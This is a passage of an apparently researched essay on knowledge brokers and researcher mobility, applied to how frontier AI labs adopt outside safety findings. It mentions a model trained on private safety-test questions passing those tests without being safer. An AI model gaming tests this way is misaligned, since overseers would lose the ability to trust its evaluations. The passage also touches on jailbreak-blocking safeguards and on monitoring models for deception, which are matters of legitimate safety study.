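This trial also measured costs, which few studies of brokering do. The broker's service cost 11,840 Canadian dollars to deliver, and the emails cost 10,611. The two groups also shared 25,744 dollars in costs such as webinars, screening tools and meetings. Minian and colleagues conclude that managers should consider emails first, because they cost less and their results were no worse.

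The small difference reflects the broker's limited service more than the value of emails. Divided among 62 teams, that service cost about 190 dollars a team, which cannot have bought much of anyone's time. A more intensive service would have widened the gap in cost, and perhaps in results. The totals also understate an advantage of emails, because sending them to another hundred practices costs almost nothing, while each additional practice takes more of a broker's time.

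The practices already had online courses, a mailing list, regular meetings with other clinicians and the software's prompts. Minian and colleagues think these may have provided much of what a broker could offer. Even so, more than 70 per cent of eligible patients in both groups did not accept the booklet, so there was room for improvement. Before the trial, only 31 per cent of surveyed staff thought their practice had the specific knowledge and skills to offer mood treatment, a problem a broker ought to be able to help with.

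The team did not account for which practices the broker had reached, or check whether staff in the comparison group read their emails. The trial therefore measured the effect of making a broker available and cannot show what regular conversations with one might achieve. Acceptance also depended on patients, some of whom would have refused the booklet however well their nurse presented it.

### Pharmacists in aged-care homes

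A more recent Australian trial, EMBRACE, placed brokers closer to the people they were meant to influence. Seven pharmacists trained as brokers worked across 19 aged-care homes for a year from October 2023, according to Monash University's *New intervention prepares pharmacists for aged care governance* (2024). They promoted a national guideline on psychotropic drugs, which affect mood and behaviour and which many homes give too readily to residents with dementia.

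The protocol, *Evidence-based Medication knowledge Brokers in Residential Aged CarE (EMBRACE)*, describes an unusual design in which every home received all three of the strategies under test, each for a different class of drug. One group of homes, for example, received only the written guideline for antidepressants, the guideline and staff education for benzodiazepines, and the guideline, education and a broker for antipsychotics. The other groups paired the strategies and drugs differently. This lets researchers compare the strategies within the same home, so a home with unusually good managers does not distort the result as it would in an ordinary trial.

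Ea, Bell and colleagues, in *Turning evidence-into-action*, report that departures from the guideline became less common under all three strategies, with no significant difference between them. Monash University's *Systems-level approaches crucial to translating research into aged care practice* is more positive, reporting that strategic, systems-level approaches significantly improved how homes followed guidelines. Both accounts can be accurate, but only the comparison between strategies shows whether a broker is worth paying for, and it found no significant advantage for the broker.

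The trial also cannot show that the strategies caused the improvement, because every drug class had a strategy and prescribing might have improved anyway. It could have missed a real benefit of using brokers, because staff who learned from a broker to review antipsychotics carefully may have started to do the same for benzodiazepines, which would improve the results of the cheaper strategies too. Neither account gives the size of the differences, so it is unclear how large a benefit the trial could have missed.

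Ea and colleagues also interviewed 34 staff. The brokers had compared prescribing with the guideline, drawn up local plans and built the advice into the homes' procedures and digital systems. This seemed to work best when they involved the home's leaders early and became part of the team. A follow-on study, *Maximising Embedded Pharmacists in AGed CAre Medication Advisory Committees (MEGA-MAC)*, pairs each pharmacist with a member of the home's medication committee, such as a nurse, in up to 15 homes. It will measure practice three times before and three times after the brokers start, without a randomised comparison.

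### What nobody has tested

All of these trials tested whether a broker adds anything to a cheap alternative. In most of them, the broker had little time for each organisation or never visited it. The results are a good reason to try sending a short summary to whoever can act on it before hiring one person to serve dozens of organisations from a distance. But they provide little evidence about what a broker could do with two days a week in one organisation. The later project in Ontario's health departments offered that, but it was not a randomised trial.

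The dose of brokering was arguably too small, though participants also accepted less help than the trials offered. Almost a third of the broker group in the Canadian trial had little or no contact with the broker, and most of the hospital managers stopped attending webinars. Sarkies and colleagues doubt that a second year would have changed this. They think brokers inside the organisation, or respected colleagues who already have the managers' trust, might do better. Minian and colleagues suggest that a remote broker may need to meet people in person at least once. But the Canadian broker offered visits and workshops, and the pharmacists in EMBRACE worked with the homes' own staff, so personal contact alone is probably not enough.

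The trials also tested only part of a knowledge broker's job. In each one, researchers had settled the advice beforehand, and the broker tried to get people to follow it. None tested whether a broker could improve research by taking users' objections back to researchers, or whether introducing the two groups would lead to changes after the broker had left. Either effect may take more than a year to appear.

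This omission matters for AI labs, because fewer safety findings are ready to use. An outside group that offered every frontier lab a monthly call would provide roughly the service these trials tested. It would take less work to send a specific finding to the person who can act on it, but outsiders may not know who that person is, since labs don't publish who decides what in model training. A broker could be worth having just to find the right recipient. The health trials identified the right recipients during recruitment by asking each organisation who made the relevant decisions.

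A design like that of EMBRACE might make a trial possible despite the small number of frontier labs. A lab could send the responsible teams written summaries of several dozen outside findings, and give a randomly chosen half of the findings to a broker as well. Researchers with access to the lab's records could then check which findings had led to a change in training, testing or deployment. The broker's teaching might also help teams use the findings that came only in writing, as may have happened in the aged-care homes, so the trial would tend to underestimate the broker's effect.

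## When intermediaries raise uptake

The three trials of brokers do not settle whether brokering works. Reviews cover a wider range of studies, including many in which brokers worked alongside the people they were trying to influence.

Bornbaum and colleagues reviewed 22 studies published up to November 2014. Only eight reported whether anyone's knowledge, skills, policies or practice had changed, and only two of those eight met the reviewers' standard of rigour. Of these two, the Canadian physiotherapy project had positive results and the health-department trial did not, so Bornbaum and colleagues called the evidence inconclusive. However, the physiotherapy project, by Russell and colleagues, deserves less weight than the trial because it had no control group.

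Cross and colleagues searched the literature from 2014 to June 2022 for studies of brokers who promoted clinical guidelines. Of the 16 studies they included, ten reported better adherence, two had mixed results and four found no significant change. Three of the six randomised trials reported better adherence, compared with seven of the ten other studies.

A difference of that size could easily be due to chance. If the ten positive results had been spread at random among the 16 studies, the randomised trials would have had three or fewer of them about 39 per cent of the time. A better reason to discount the other seven positive results is that they all came from studies without a control group. The only non-randomised study with a control group had mixed results.

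Without a control group, other changes at a hospital may explain an improvement, and so may regression to the mean if hospitals appoint brokers when their figures are unusually bad. In one study only 14 of 75 nurses completed all the assessments, and those 14 were probably among the keenest. Three of the ten non-randomised studies relied on reports from patients or staff. In one of these, patients reported better adherence but professionals did not. Hospitals also have little reason to publish results when a broker achieved nothing.

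### Six randomised trials

The randomised trials in the review by Cross and colleagues measured quite different things.

| Subject of the guideline | What the trial measured | Result (95 per cent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Head injury | Patients who received appropriate screening | Odds ratio 20.1 (6.8 to 59.3) |
| Pregnancy | Patients who reported receiving assessment, advice and care | Odds ratio 2.32 (1.94 to 2.76) |
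| Hand hygiene | Staff compliance | Improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them |
| Stroke | 23 measures of the quality of care | No significant difference in any |
| Cancer pain | Patients whose pain fell | Odds ratio 1.12 (0.79 to 1.60) |
| Dialysis | Patients who started dialysis early | 2.6 percentage points lower (11.7 lower to 6.5 higher) |

The first two effects are large. An odds ratio of 2.32 would raise a rate of 30 per cent to about 50 per cent, and one of 20.1 would raise a rate of 10 per cent to almost 70 per cent.

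The hand hygiene trial compared brokers chosen by their colleagues with brokers chosen by management. Since both groups had brokers, it should not count as a success for brokers. That leaves two positive trials out of five. In both, the researchers or other staff did some of the work expected of a broker, so it is unclear how much the broker contributed. These two trials were also the only studies in the review to report cost-effectiveness, and neither showed that its intervention was cost-effective.

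The negative results are also inconclusive. The cancer trial measured patients' pain, so staff might have followed the guideline more closely without the trial detecting it. The dialysis trial's interval is wide enough to include a substantial change in practice.

### Why counting positive studies misleads

Torabiardakani, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Knowledge Translation Strategies for Guideline Implementation*, criticise an earlier overview of 36 reviews for counting significant results. This method ignores effect sizes, study weights and confidence intervals.

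Counting significant results can also make a useful intervention look unreliable. Suppose brokers always improve practice a little, but each trial is so small that it has only an even chance of detecting the improvement. About half the trials would then find no significant effect, which is roughly what Cross and colleagues found. The count would be similar if brokers worked very well in half of all hospitals and did nothing in the rest. A hospital deciding whether to hire a broker would want to know which is true, but Cross and colleagues could not pool the results to find out because the guidelines, interventions and outcomes differed too much.

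Reviews of managers and policy-makers rest on even less evidence. LaRocca, Yost and colleagues (2012), in *The effectiveness of knowledge translation strategies used in public health*, found five eligible studies among more than 64,000 titles. Sarkies, Bowles and colleagues (2017), in *The effectiveness of research implementation strategies for promoting evidence-informed policy*, found three experiments. Both reviews report disappointing results for brokers, but both rely on the same Canadian health-department trial, which is also one of Bornbaum and colleagues' two rigorous studies, so the three reviews' findings on brokers are not independent.

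Two protocols describe broader reviews that are planned. Torabiardakani and colleagues plan to update the overview on guidelines and to report the direction of each strategy's effect and the certainty of the evidence, instead of counting significant results. Nduku, Ategeka and colleagues (2024), in *Protocol*, plan to review ways of getting policy-makers to use evidence. They build on a map of more than 600 studies, which typically measured people's ability, motivation or opportunity to use evidence rather than whether they used it. Their scheme lists ordinary brokers under interaction between researchers and decision-makers, and embedded brokers under changes to an organisation's structure. An average for either category would therefore include more than brokers, such as conferences or secondments.

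### Related roles with more trials

Several roles that do part of a broker's work have a longer record in trials than brokers do. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, has reviewed two of them. *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* (2007) covers academic detailing and similar visits to clinicians, and *Are local opinion leaders effective in promoting best practice of healthcare professionals* (2019) covers opinion leaders.

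*Achieving change in primary care* is a review of reviews. Its main figures on practice facilitators, who support primary care practices, come from a meta-analysis by Baskerville and colleagues. *Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials* (Jolliffe, Lannin and colleagues, 2025) covers champions who work at the site that is meant to change.

| Role | Trials behind the figure | Result | What it measures |
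|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach visitor | 28 | 5.6 percentage points (middle half of results 3.0 to 9.0) | Median gain in compliance with recommended practice |
| Opinion leader | 18 | 10.8 percentage points (middle half 3.5 to 14.6) | Median gain in compliance with recommended practice |
| Practice facilitator | 23 | 0.56 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.68) | Average gain on the outcomes each trial used |
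| Champion | 13 | 7 trials improved | Trials with a gain on at least one measure of implementation |

The first two figures use the same units but come from different comparisons, so they don't show that opinion leaders are twice as effective as visitors. The outreach figure is for visits compared against no intervention, while the opinion leader figure combines several kinds of comparison. The best estimate of what an opinion leader adds comes from trials in which both groups received the same other measures, where the median gain was 7.1 points and the middle half of results ran from −1.4 to 19. Cochrane rates the evidence on compliance as moderately certain, but found only three studies of patient outcomes and none of costs.

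Outreach visits affected prescribing most consistently, with a median gain of 4.8 points and the middle half of results between 3.0 and 6.5. For other kinds of practice, such as screening, the median gain was 6.0 points, but the middle half of results ranged from 3.6 to 16.0, and Cochrane could not explain the variation.

The broker trials could have had null results even if brokers were as effective as typical outreach visitors. That would mean a gain of five or six points, and the Ontario smoking trial could reliably detect only gains of about ten points or more. The trials also compared brokers with emails or documents, which may have some effect themselves.

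#### How strong is the case for facilitation?

An effect of 0.56 standard deviations would move a practice from the middle of the comparison group to about the 71st percentile. Summaries of Baskerville and colleagues' work often add that facilitated practices were 2.76 times more likely to adopt guidelines. This figure is almost certainly the same effect expressed as an odds ratio. The standard conversion, which multiplies a standardised effect by π/√3 and takes the exponential, turns 0.56 into 2.76 and reproduces both ends of the published interval (2.18 to 3.43). If 40 per cent of practices would follow a guideline anyway, an odds ratio of 2.76 implies that about 65 per cent would do so with a facilitator, which is 1.6 times as many, not 2.76.

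Baskerville and colleagues' analysis also showed some signs of publication bias, and several other trials have had less favourable results. *The effectiveness of a semi-tailored facilitator-based intervention to optimise chronic care management*, a large Danish trial, found no effect on its primary outcome, though some secondary outcomes improved. It used data from administrative registers, while most of the earlier trials were smaller and used questionnaires or audits of patient records. People with an interest in the result can influence a questionnaire more easily than a register.

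*Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* includes an American trial with 591 patients in which an outreach coordinator prompted doctors and arranged appointments. Systolic blood pressure fell by 10.1 points with the coordinator and 9.1 without, but the difference was not significant.

Some economic evidence favours facilitation. *A real-world stepped wedge cluster randomized trial of practice facilitation* cites an analysis that estimated a 40 per cent return on spending for one preventive care programme. Although this evidence comes from a single programme, there is even less such evidence for brokers.

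#### Champions

The evidence on champions is harder to use. Jolliffe and colleagues aimed to review how trials trained champions rather than how well champions worked, and they did not pool the effects. A gain on at least one measure is also a lenient test, because a trial with 20 unrelated measures has about a 40 per cent chance of finding a significant improvement on at least one by luck. Of the eight trials that measured patient outcomes, three found an improvement.

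Jolliffe and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which champions improved the use of best practice across whole facilities but not consistently among individual professionals. Poor preparation may be part of the problem. Twelve of the 15 trials in their own review trained the champions, but only two taught them how to change behaviour or organisations.

The evidence on outreach visitors and opinion leaders gives fair reason to think that a person can improve practice by several percentage points. Brokers do much of the same work, so they can probably sometimes do the same. But the results vary so much that where an organisation puts its broker matters a great deal.

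### Four conditions for brokering to work

The case for hiring a broker in a particular organisation depends on four premises:

1. The obstacle to using the research is one that a broker can remove.
2. The broker has enough standing with the users for them to listen.
3. The broker is in contact with them often enough.
4. The users have the authority to act.

If all four conditions hold, a broker should raise uptake, though a cheaper method might remove the same obstacle. Few trials have deliberately varied any of these conditions, so most of the evidence comes from comparing studies that also differ in other ways.

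#### An obstacle the broker can remove

Brokers seem to do better when the change is simple. Cross and colleagues note that brokers had no significant effect on the stroke and dialysis guidelines, which required several professions or a whole organisation to change. Elsewhere, brokers have persuaded staff to take up simple assessment tools. Cross and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it is only a reasonable guess.

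In a Norwegian trial described by LaRocca and colleagues, public health practitioners received a workshop on evidence-based practice, help with finding information, access to a discussion list and three newsletters. They ended up knowing more than a comparison group that had only library services, but their practice did not improve to match, which suggests that lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle.

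It is less clear whether brokers do more for organisations that already value research. In the health-department trial, the broker seemed to help departments that placed less value on research, while in the physiotherapy project, therapists in research-minded organisations used one of the tools more. Bornbaum and colleagues see a conflict between these findings, but both could be true, because those therapists might have used the tool more even without a broker.

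#### Standing with the users

Trials of opinion leaders are good evidence that respected people can change practice, since most of the trials identified the leaders by asking staff which colleagues they looked to. The evidence that respect caused the change is weaker, because the trials rarely compared opinion leaders with less respected people doing the same work.

The hand hygiene trial came closer to testing this. Brokers chosen by colleagues did no better than brokers chosen by managers. But the researchers told both groups that management had made the choice, so the trial tested only whether colleagues pick more effective people. It could not show whether staff listen more to someone they know they have picked.

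*Determinants that influence knowledge brokers' and opinion leaders' role* (Gaid, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) is a realist review of brokers in rehabilitation, which means it examines the circumstances and mechanisms that lead to a result and does not estimate an average effect. According to Cross and colleagues, it found that brokers should work inside the organisation and have adequate clinical, interpersonal and communication skills. This advice is sensible, but slides by Gaid (2023) show that it rests on nine studies.

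The studies collected by Cross and colleagues do not clearly support the advice to put brokers inside the organisation. Eight of the 13 studies with an internal broker were positive, as were two of the three with an external broker. The comparison is weak because both positive studies of external brokers were uncontrolled. Bornbaum and colleagues suggest that location may help explain why the physiotherapists succeeded and the visiting health-department broker did not, but those two studies also differed in design, task and outcome.

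An outside group that wants to influence a frontier lab can hire a broker with the right technical skills, but it needs the lab's agreement to place that person inside.

#### Enough contact

Frequent contact appears to help. *Enabling Continuous Quality Improvement in Practice* cites Baskerville and colleagues, who found that facilitation was significantly more effective when facilitators came more often or stayed longer, and when they tailored their help to the practice. It also describes a large trial in Vietnam in which trained lay facilitators supported community groups. Newborn deaths had fallen significantly after three years, much longer than most broker trials last. In a small American study of mental health clinics, adherence to a guideline rose at one site but not at a second, which had lost its broker.

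Randomised evidence on the amount of support is less encouraging. An American trial gave community clinics low, medium or high levels of support with prescribing for patients with diabetes. Jolliffe and colleagues report an improvement for seven champion trials, and this trial is not one of them. Projects with more intensive support may also have more money and keener staff, which could explain part of the pattern that Baskerville and colleagues found.

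Sometimes a single meeting is enough to raise uptake. Nduku and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors, half of whom were invited to a session on research about reminder letters to taxpayers. Fifteen to 24 months later, the invitation had made municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters. Reminder letters are easy to understand and copy, so the mayors did not need regular visits from a broker.

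#### Authority to act

The Brazilian experiment also met the fourth condition, because it brought the research to people who could implement it. Nduku and colleagues describe a similar success in the United States, where a programme connected researchers with congressional offices working on child and family policy. Those offices used research more in the bills they introduced. The study measured something the participants could change, since an office can introduce a bill but cannot pass it alone.

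The 2017 review by Sarkies and colleagues supports this condition less directly. Across 16 non-experimental studies, people associated success with an imperative for change, followed by trust, a shared vision and practical ways of making the change. All of these depended on good communication and resources. Brokers can build trust and help people communicate, but managers usually have to supply the imperative and the resources. These studies recorded what people believed had mattered, so they cannot show that success requires every step.

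When users lack the time or authority to act, it may be better to employ someone to do the recommended work than to employ an intermediary. *Improving chronic disease prevention and screening in primary care* reports a Canadian trial of both approaches. In one, a facilitator worked with the practice as a whole. In the other, a member of the practice's staff trained as a prevention practitioner and saw patients in dedicated visits. The facilitator had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, with no clear benefit, and the practitioner had an effect of 1.45. The facilitator influenced patients indirectly, and seven months may have been too short for that influence to show. Even so, a lab that wanted to use an outside safety finding might gain more by giving an engineer time to build it into a model than by hiring a broker to explain it to engineers who have no time.

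## Researchers who move between outside groups and AI labs

A frontier lab that wants to use an outside safety finding can also hire the researcher who produced it. The researcher already understands the method and, as an employee, can work on the lab's own models, which an outside broker usually cannot do. Researchers also leave labs for universities, non-profits and government institutes, where their knowledge of how a lab works may be useful.

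Suppose a university researcher has spent three years developing a way to monitor AI models for deception, and a lab hires her. Hiring her adds something only if part of her knowledge is hard to convey on paper, because otherwise the lab's engineers could have learned the method from her papers. She also has to keep using that knowledge, which she won't do if the lab gives her a different job. Her colleagues have to adopt the method too, or the lab will probably lose it when she leaves. And if the lab is to keep learning from her old research group, she has to maintain her ties to that group.

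Nobody seems to have tested these premises at AI labs. The best evidence comes from patents. They name their inventors and cite earlier patents, so economists can follow an inventor from one firm to another and count how often each firm cites the inventor's work.

### What inventors bring with them

Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, asked whether firms use an inventor's earlier patents more after hiring that inventor. They measured how much a firm's citations of the recruit's old patents changed after the move, and compared this with the change for closely matched patents. A simple comparison would exaggerate the effect, because firms tend to hire people whose work already interests them.

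*Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2011) estimates that hiring an inventor increases a firm's use of that inventor's earlier inventions by 219 per cent. The working paper version put the increase at 202 per cent. Almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own earlier inventions.

A firm that would have cited a group of old patents ten times without hiring their inventors would cite those patents about 32 times after hiring the inventors. The recruits would account for about ten of the 22 extra citations and their new colleagues for about 12. Colleagues evidently learn some of what a recruit knows. But the recruit's own share stayed important over time, so a firm could lose much of the benefit if the recruit left.

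It is less clear whether the recruits carried knowledge that was hard to write down. Patents are public, so the hiring firm could have read them before it hired the recruits. The increase may mean that people need an inventor's help to use a patent, or only that recruits told their colleagues which patents to read, which could have been done in writing.

The estimate may also be too high. A firm that decides to enter a new field will probably both hire people from that field and cite the field's patents more, even if the recruits pass on no knowledge. Patent examiners add some citations, so a citation does not always mean the inventor used the earlier work. Recruits are also not typical inventors. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of IBM, found that an inventor's chance of moving to another firm was related to the quality of their work.

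### When colleagues learn from a recruit

In *Learning-by-hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) examined when recruits bring knowledge to a new firm. They studied the patents of engineers who had left American firms for firms elsewhere, using regressions for count data such as numbers of citations. Knowledge was more likely to transfer when the hiring firm relied less on its own past inventions, when the engineer's expertise was distant from the firm's, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technology.

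If this carries over to AI, a lab with a large team studying how models work internally will learn less from adding another specialist to it than from hiring someone in a field the lab has neglected, though the lab still needs enough absorptive capacity to understand the newcomer. The finding about core technology is less encouraging for safety, because a frontier lab's core technology is the training of its main models. A recruit may find it easier to introduce a new method to a side project than to the training run where it would matter most.

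*When do firms learn by hiring?* offers an explanation for such resistance, based on a computer simulation of firms. When a firm's practices fit together closely, meaning that they strongly reinforce one another (Esade, *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge*), employees find it harder to abandon their old approach and keep pulling the organisation back to it. Training a large AI model plausibly involves such closely linked practices, since a change that makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often may also make it refuse harmless ones. In the simulation, struggling firms in complex environments also learned less effectively when they hired many people at once, because the recruits gave conflicting advice. A simulation can show that these mechanisms are possible, but not how common they are.

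There is some evidence from scientists too. *Learning by hiring*, a study of 94 American university chemical engineering departments over time, found that hiring new scientists improved the research performance of those already there. The benefit was greater for existing members who had joined recently, and in departments that had a narrower range of expertise or whose members collaborated more. But a productive new colleague may simply make everyone else work harder, and the study identifies such social comparison as one of its two main mechanisms. Its results are therefore weaker evidence of knowledge transfer than the patent citations.

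### What flows back to the old employer

A firm loses an inventor's skills when she leaves, but her former colleagues may keep talking to her. In *Gone but not forgotten*, Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006) estimated that about 50 per cent more knowledge flowed to an inventor's previous location than if the inventor had never lived there. Institutional links accounted for a large part of this effect, so former colleagues probably contributed more to it than former neighbours did.

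In *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, Rosenkopf and Corredoira (2010) found that semiconductor firms that lost employees were more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired them. This suggests that mobility spreads knowledge through relationships as well as skills, because the firm an employee left should gain nothing if knowledge moved only with the employee's skills. Oettl and Agrawal (2008) apply similar reasoning to inventors who move between countries.

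This pattern could also have causes other than friendship. A firm that has just lost staff to a competitor has good reason to watch that competitor, and might start citing its patents even if nobody stayed in touch. Still, three of the four premises have reasonable support: recruits go on using what they know, colleagues adopt some of it, and some knowledge returns to the old employer.

A more serious limitation of these studies, when applied to AI safety, is that patent citations do not establish uptake. A citation shows that someone at a firm built on an earlier invention, but the firm may never have sold a product based on either invention. Citations are still closer to evidence of use than a survey of opinions is.

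### Who joins the labs

Fellowships are the best-documented route into AI safety work. MATS, the largest with published figures, is a research programme of about 12 weeks that pairs fellows with mentors from labs, evaluators and other organisations. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a recruitment notice, 446 fellows had taken part over four years. Anthropic and OpenAI also run fellowships.

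| People counted | Figure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni | About 80 per cent work in AI safety or security | Covers all employers, not only labs |
| MATS alumni who finished before 2025 | More than 200 at labs, evaluators, government bodies and research groups | No separate figure for labs |
| Past cohorts of Anthropic fellows | More than 35 per cent joined Anthropic full-time to work on AI safety | Does not show whether they brought outside research with them |
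| Alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS | About 30 of 647 at frontier labs outside safety teams | A quick estimate without a formal definition |

The figure of more than 200 comes from *Apply to MATS 9.0*, which names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the UK's AI Security Institute, the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, and several others, so the figure doesn't show how many alumni work inside labs. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* describes the data behind the last row. One person compiled them from the alumni's public profiles, and they also show that more than a tenth of alumni went on to another fellowship.

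A MATS survey of alumni from the third quarter of 2025 cannot fill the gap. Its breakdown by cohort implies that about 81 per cent of 106 respondents had worked for a frontier lab and about 95 per cent for an AI safety organisation, so most must count in both groups. The analysis does not define a frontier lab. Respondents also chose whether to take part, and engaged and successful alumni were more likely to do so, according to the analysis.

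In the survey, 32 alumni said they had gained greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Alumni could later use their connections to share findings between organisations, but a stronger CV mainly benefits the alumni themselves.

Joining a lab also does not mean joining its safety team. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey, three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model, though one of the two described the job as combining pretraining with alignment.

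#### Fellowships run by labs

Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on a research question, with about 15,000 dollars a month for computing, and are expected to produce public work, such as a paper. More than 65 per cent have published work from their fellowship. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that between 25 and 50 per cent of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure for those who joined.

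This is a high rate of hiring, but it may not bring in much outside knowledge. Anthropic's staff propose projects that follow the company's research priorities, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. A fellow who then joins the company may bring back a project that began there. The programme resembles a long job trial as much as a channel for outside findings. Some fellows would probably have joined a lab without it, and the placement figures cannot show how many.

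Anthropic gives one example of a fellow's work changing its practice. The fellow developed a method that blocks whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from only a few examples. According to the company, the method became a key part of its safeguards for models deployed under ASL-3, a set of stricter protections for models that could do more harm if misused. That counts as uptake and is better evidence than a hiring rate, though the only account comes from the company.

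The OpenAI (2026) fellowship is a pilot running from September 2026 to February 2027, so there are no placement figures yet. Fellows receive a stipend, mentoring and credits for using OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems. They can learn from their mentors how the company approaches a problem, but they cannot test methods on unreleased models, which makes the arrangement safer for OpenAI but limits what fellows can learn.

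Researchers could test the effect of hiring more directly by adapting Singh and Agrawal's method. Labs publish papers and safety reports, so researchers could count how often a lab cites someone's earlier work before and after hiring her, and compare this with similar work by people it did not hire. This would miss anything the lab did in secret. It would also need a reasonable number of recruits, but several hundred people have now passed through these fellowships.

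### Who leaves

There are no comparable counts of people who leave labs for evaluators or government, but individual cases are easy to find. Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, founded the non-profit from which METR grew and later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving went from Google DeepMind to the British institute. Such cases do not show what people achieve after they move.

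Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. Benton's main reason, given in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), is that people outside the companies cannot see what is happening at the frontier. Benton wants to show that independent checks are possible, and calls for companies to disclose more about the pace of progress and safety incidents. Someone who has worked on a lab's safety team should know which records are worth asking for, which plausibly helps an evaluator. It is too early to tell whether the move has changed any lab's practice.

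The best-known departure of that autumn was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself. *'They're playing with our lives'* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Coxon was leaving the industry. Coxon did not work on safety research at the labs or take a job with an outside safety group, so the resignation is not an example of either kind of move.

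The resignation did carry information to the public. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) points out that other people had left AI labs with similar warnings, but this time important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly agreed. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, in a statement quoted in *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026).

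Shaya Zarkesh, who had led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, left around the same time and published an open letter to former colleagues on 1 December. Three departures from one company within a few weeks attracted a great deal of attention, but they do not show whether safety-minded staff were leaving unusually fast. Judging that would require knowing how many people joined and left in the same period, including those who left without a public statement.

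### What a mover may carry

Employers in this industry usually require staff to keep confidential information secret during and after their employment, and trade secret law gives employers further protection. These rules do not normally cover general skills and experience. In California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, courts will not enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. A researcher can therefore usually change jobs freely, but she may not use or share her former employer's confidential information in the new job.

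A researcher who leaves a lab for an evaluator can bring knowledge of how large models are trained, which tests tend to mislead and how a lab makes decisions. She generally cannot disclose unpublished results, code, training methods or incident records. Suppose she knows that an internal test found a flaw in a safeguard. She can suggest that her new employer test safeguards of that type, as any competent evaluator might, but she cannot say that the lab already knows about the flaw, and even a very specific suggestion could reveal that it does.

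Some agreements also restrict opinions. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit documents put departing employees' vested shares at risk if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped this condition after press reports and released former staff from the promise. A researcher bound by such a promise might be unable to tell outsiders that a lab ignores a certain kind of evidence, even if saying so would reveal no secrets.

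Researchers who move from outside groups to labs face fewer obstacles to sharing what they know, because academics publish most of it. But an evaluation group may have seen confidential material from several labs, and an employee who leaves to join one of them cannot pass on what she learned about the others. She may also know the private questions in her old employer's safety tests. If the lab trained a model on those questions, the model could pass the tests without being any safer.

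Confidentiality probably limits the flow of knowledge from AI labs back to outside groups more than anything else. A semiconductor engineer could read a former colleague's patents and call to ask about them. A university researcher can still discuss published papers with a colleague who has joined a frontier lab, but the lab's most useful information, such as why a method failed on its newest model, may never be published.

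### The dispute over working inside labs

In the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, dated 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded staff to quit (Bengio, 2026). Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind current AI models, and addressed the letter partly to former students. He accepts that insiders have far more information and resources for doing good than the public has, but argues that their safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough. He thinks this work tends to lose out when it conflicts with releasing the next model.

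Bengio also warns about motivated reasoning, having dismissed colleagues' concerns for years because accepting them would have meant giving up enjoyable work. The letter's alternative is to work for organisations without shareholders, such as LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than 200 million dollars to its work. Bengio was therefore recruiting as well as advising, though someone who believes the argument would naturally want to build an alternative.

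No safety researcher at a lab seems to have published a direct reply to the letter, but the case for staying was already familiar. Benton describes safety staff who fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they left. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger, but said that Anthropic was trying its best, though it had no plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Some lab jobs also give a person direct influence over a product. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a move from a research post at a large charitable funder to a role helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, and the document that sets out how it should behave, on which an outsider can only comment.

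Critics doubt that good intentions inside a lab improve the overall result. Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, reports Zarkesh's view that Anthropic's belief in its own unique trustworthiness gave it a reason to stay ahead, which sped up the race and made cooperation harder. Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, does not claim to know whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology more safely than others would. But Soares argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

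Much of this disagreement is about whether labs should build such systems at all, and evidence on knowledge translation cannot settle that. A lab could adopt every useful safety finding and still build something it cannot control. One narrower question that is relevant to uptake is whether safety staff have the authority to act on what they know. If Bengio is right that labs set safety work aside whenever it would delay a release, hiring more safety staff will not help much, just as brokers achieved little with hospital staff who could not change how a service ran.

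If the call succeeded and most of a lab's safety researchers left, the lab might have nobody able to apply outside research. LawZero or a university might discover a better way to control AI models, but the lab would still need people able to understand it, test it and argue for it. This is a real drawback of a mass departure, and the letter does not address it. It is a much weaker reason for any one person to stay, because a large safety team can lose a member and still keep up with outside research.

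### When a mover is a broker

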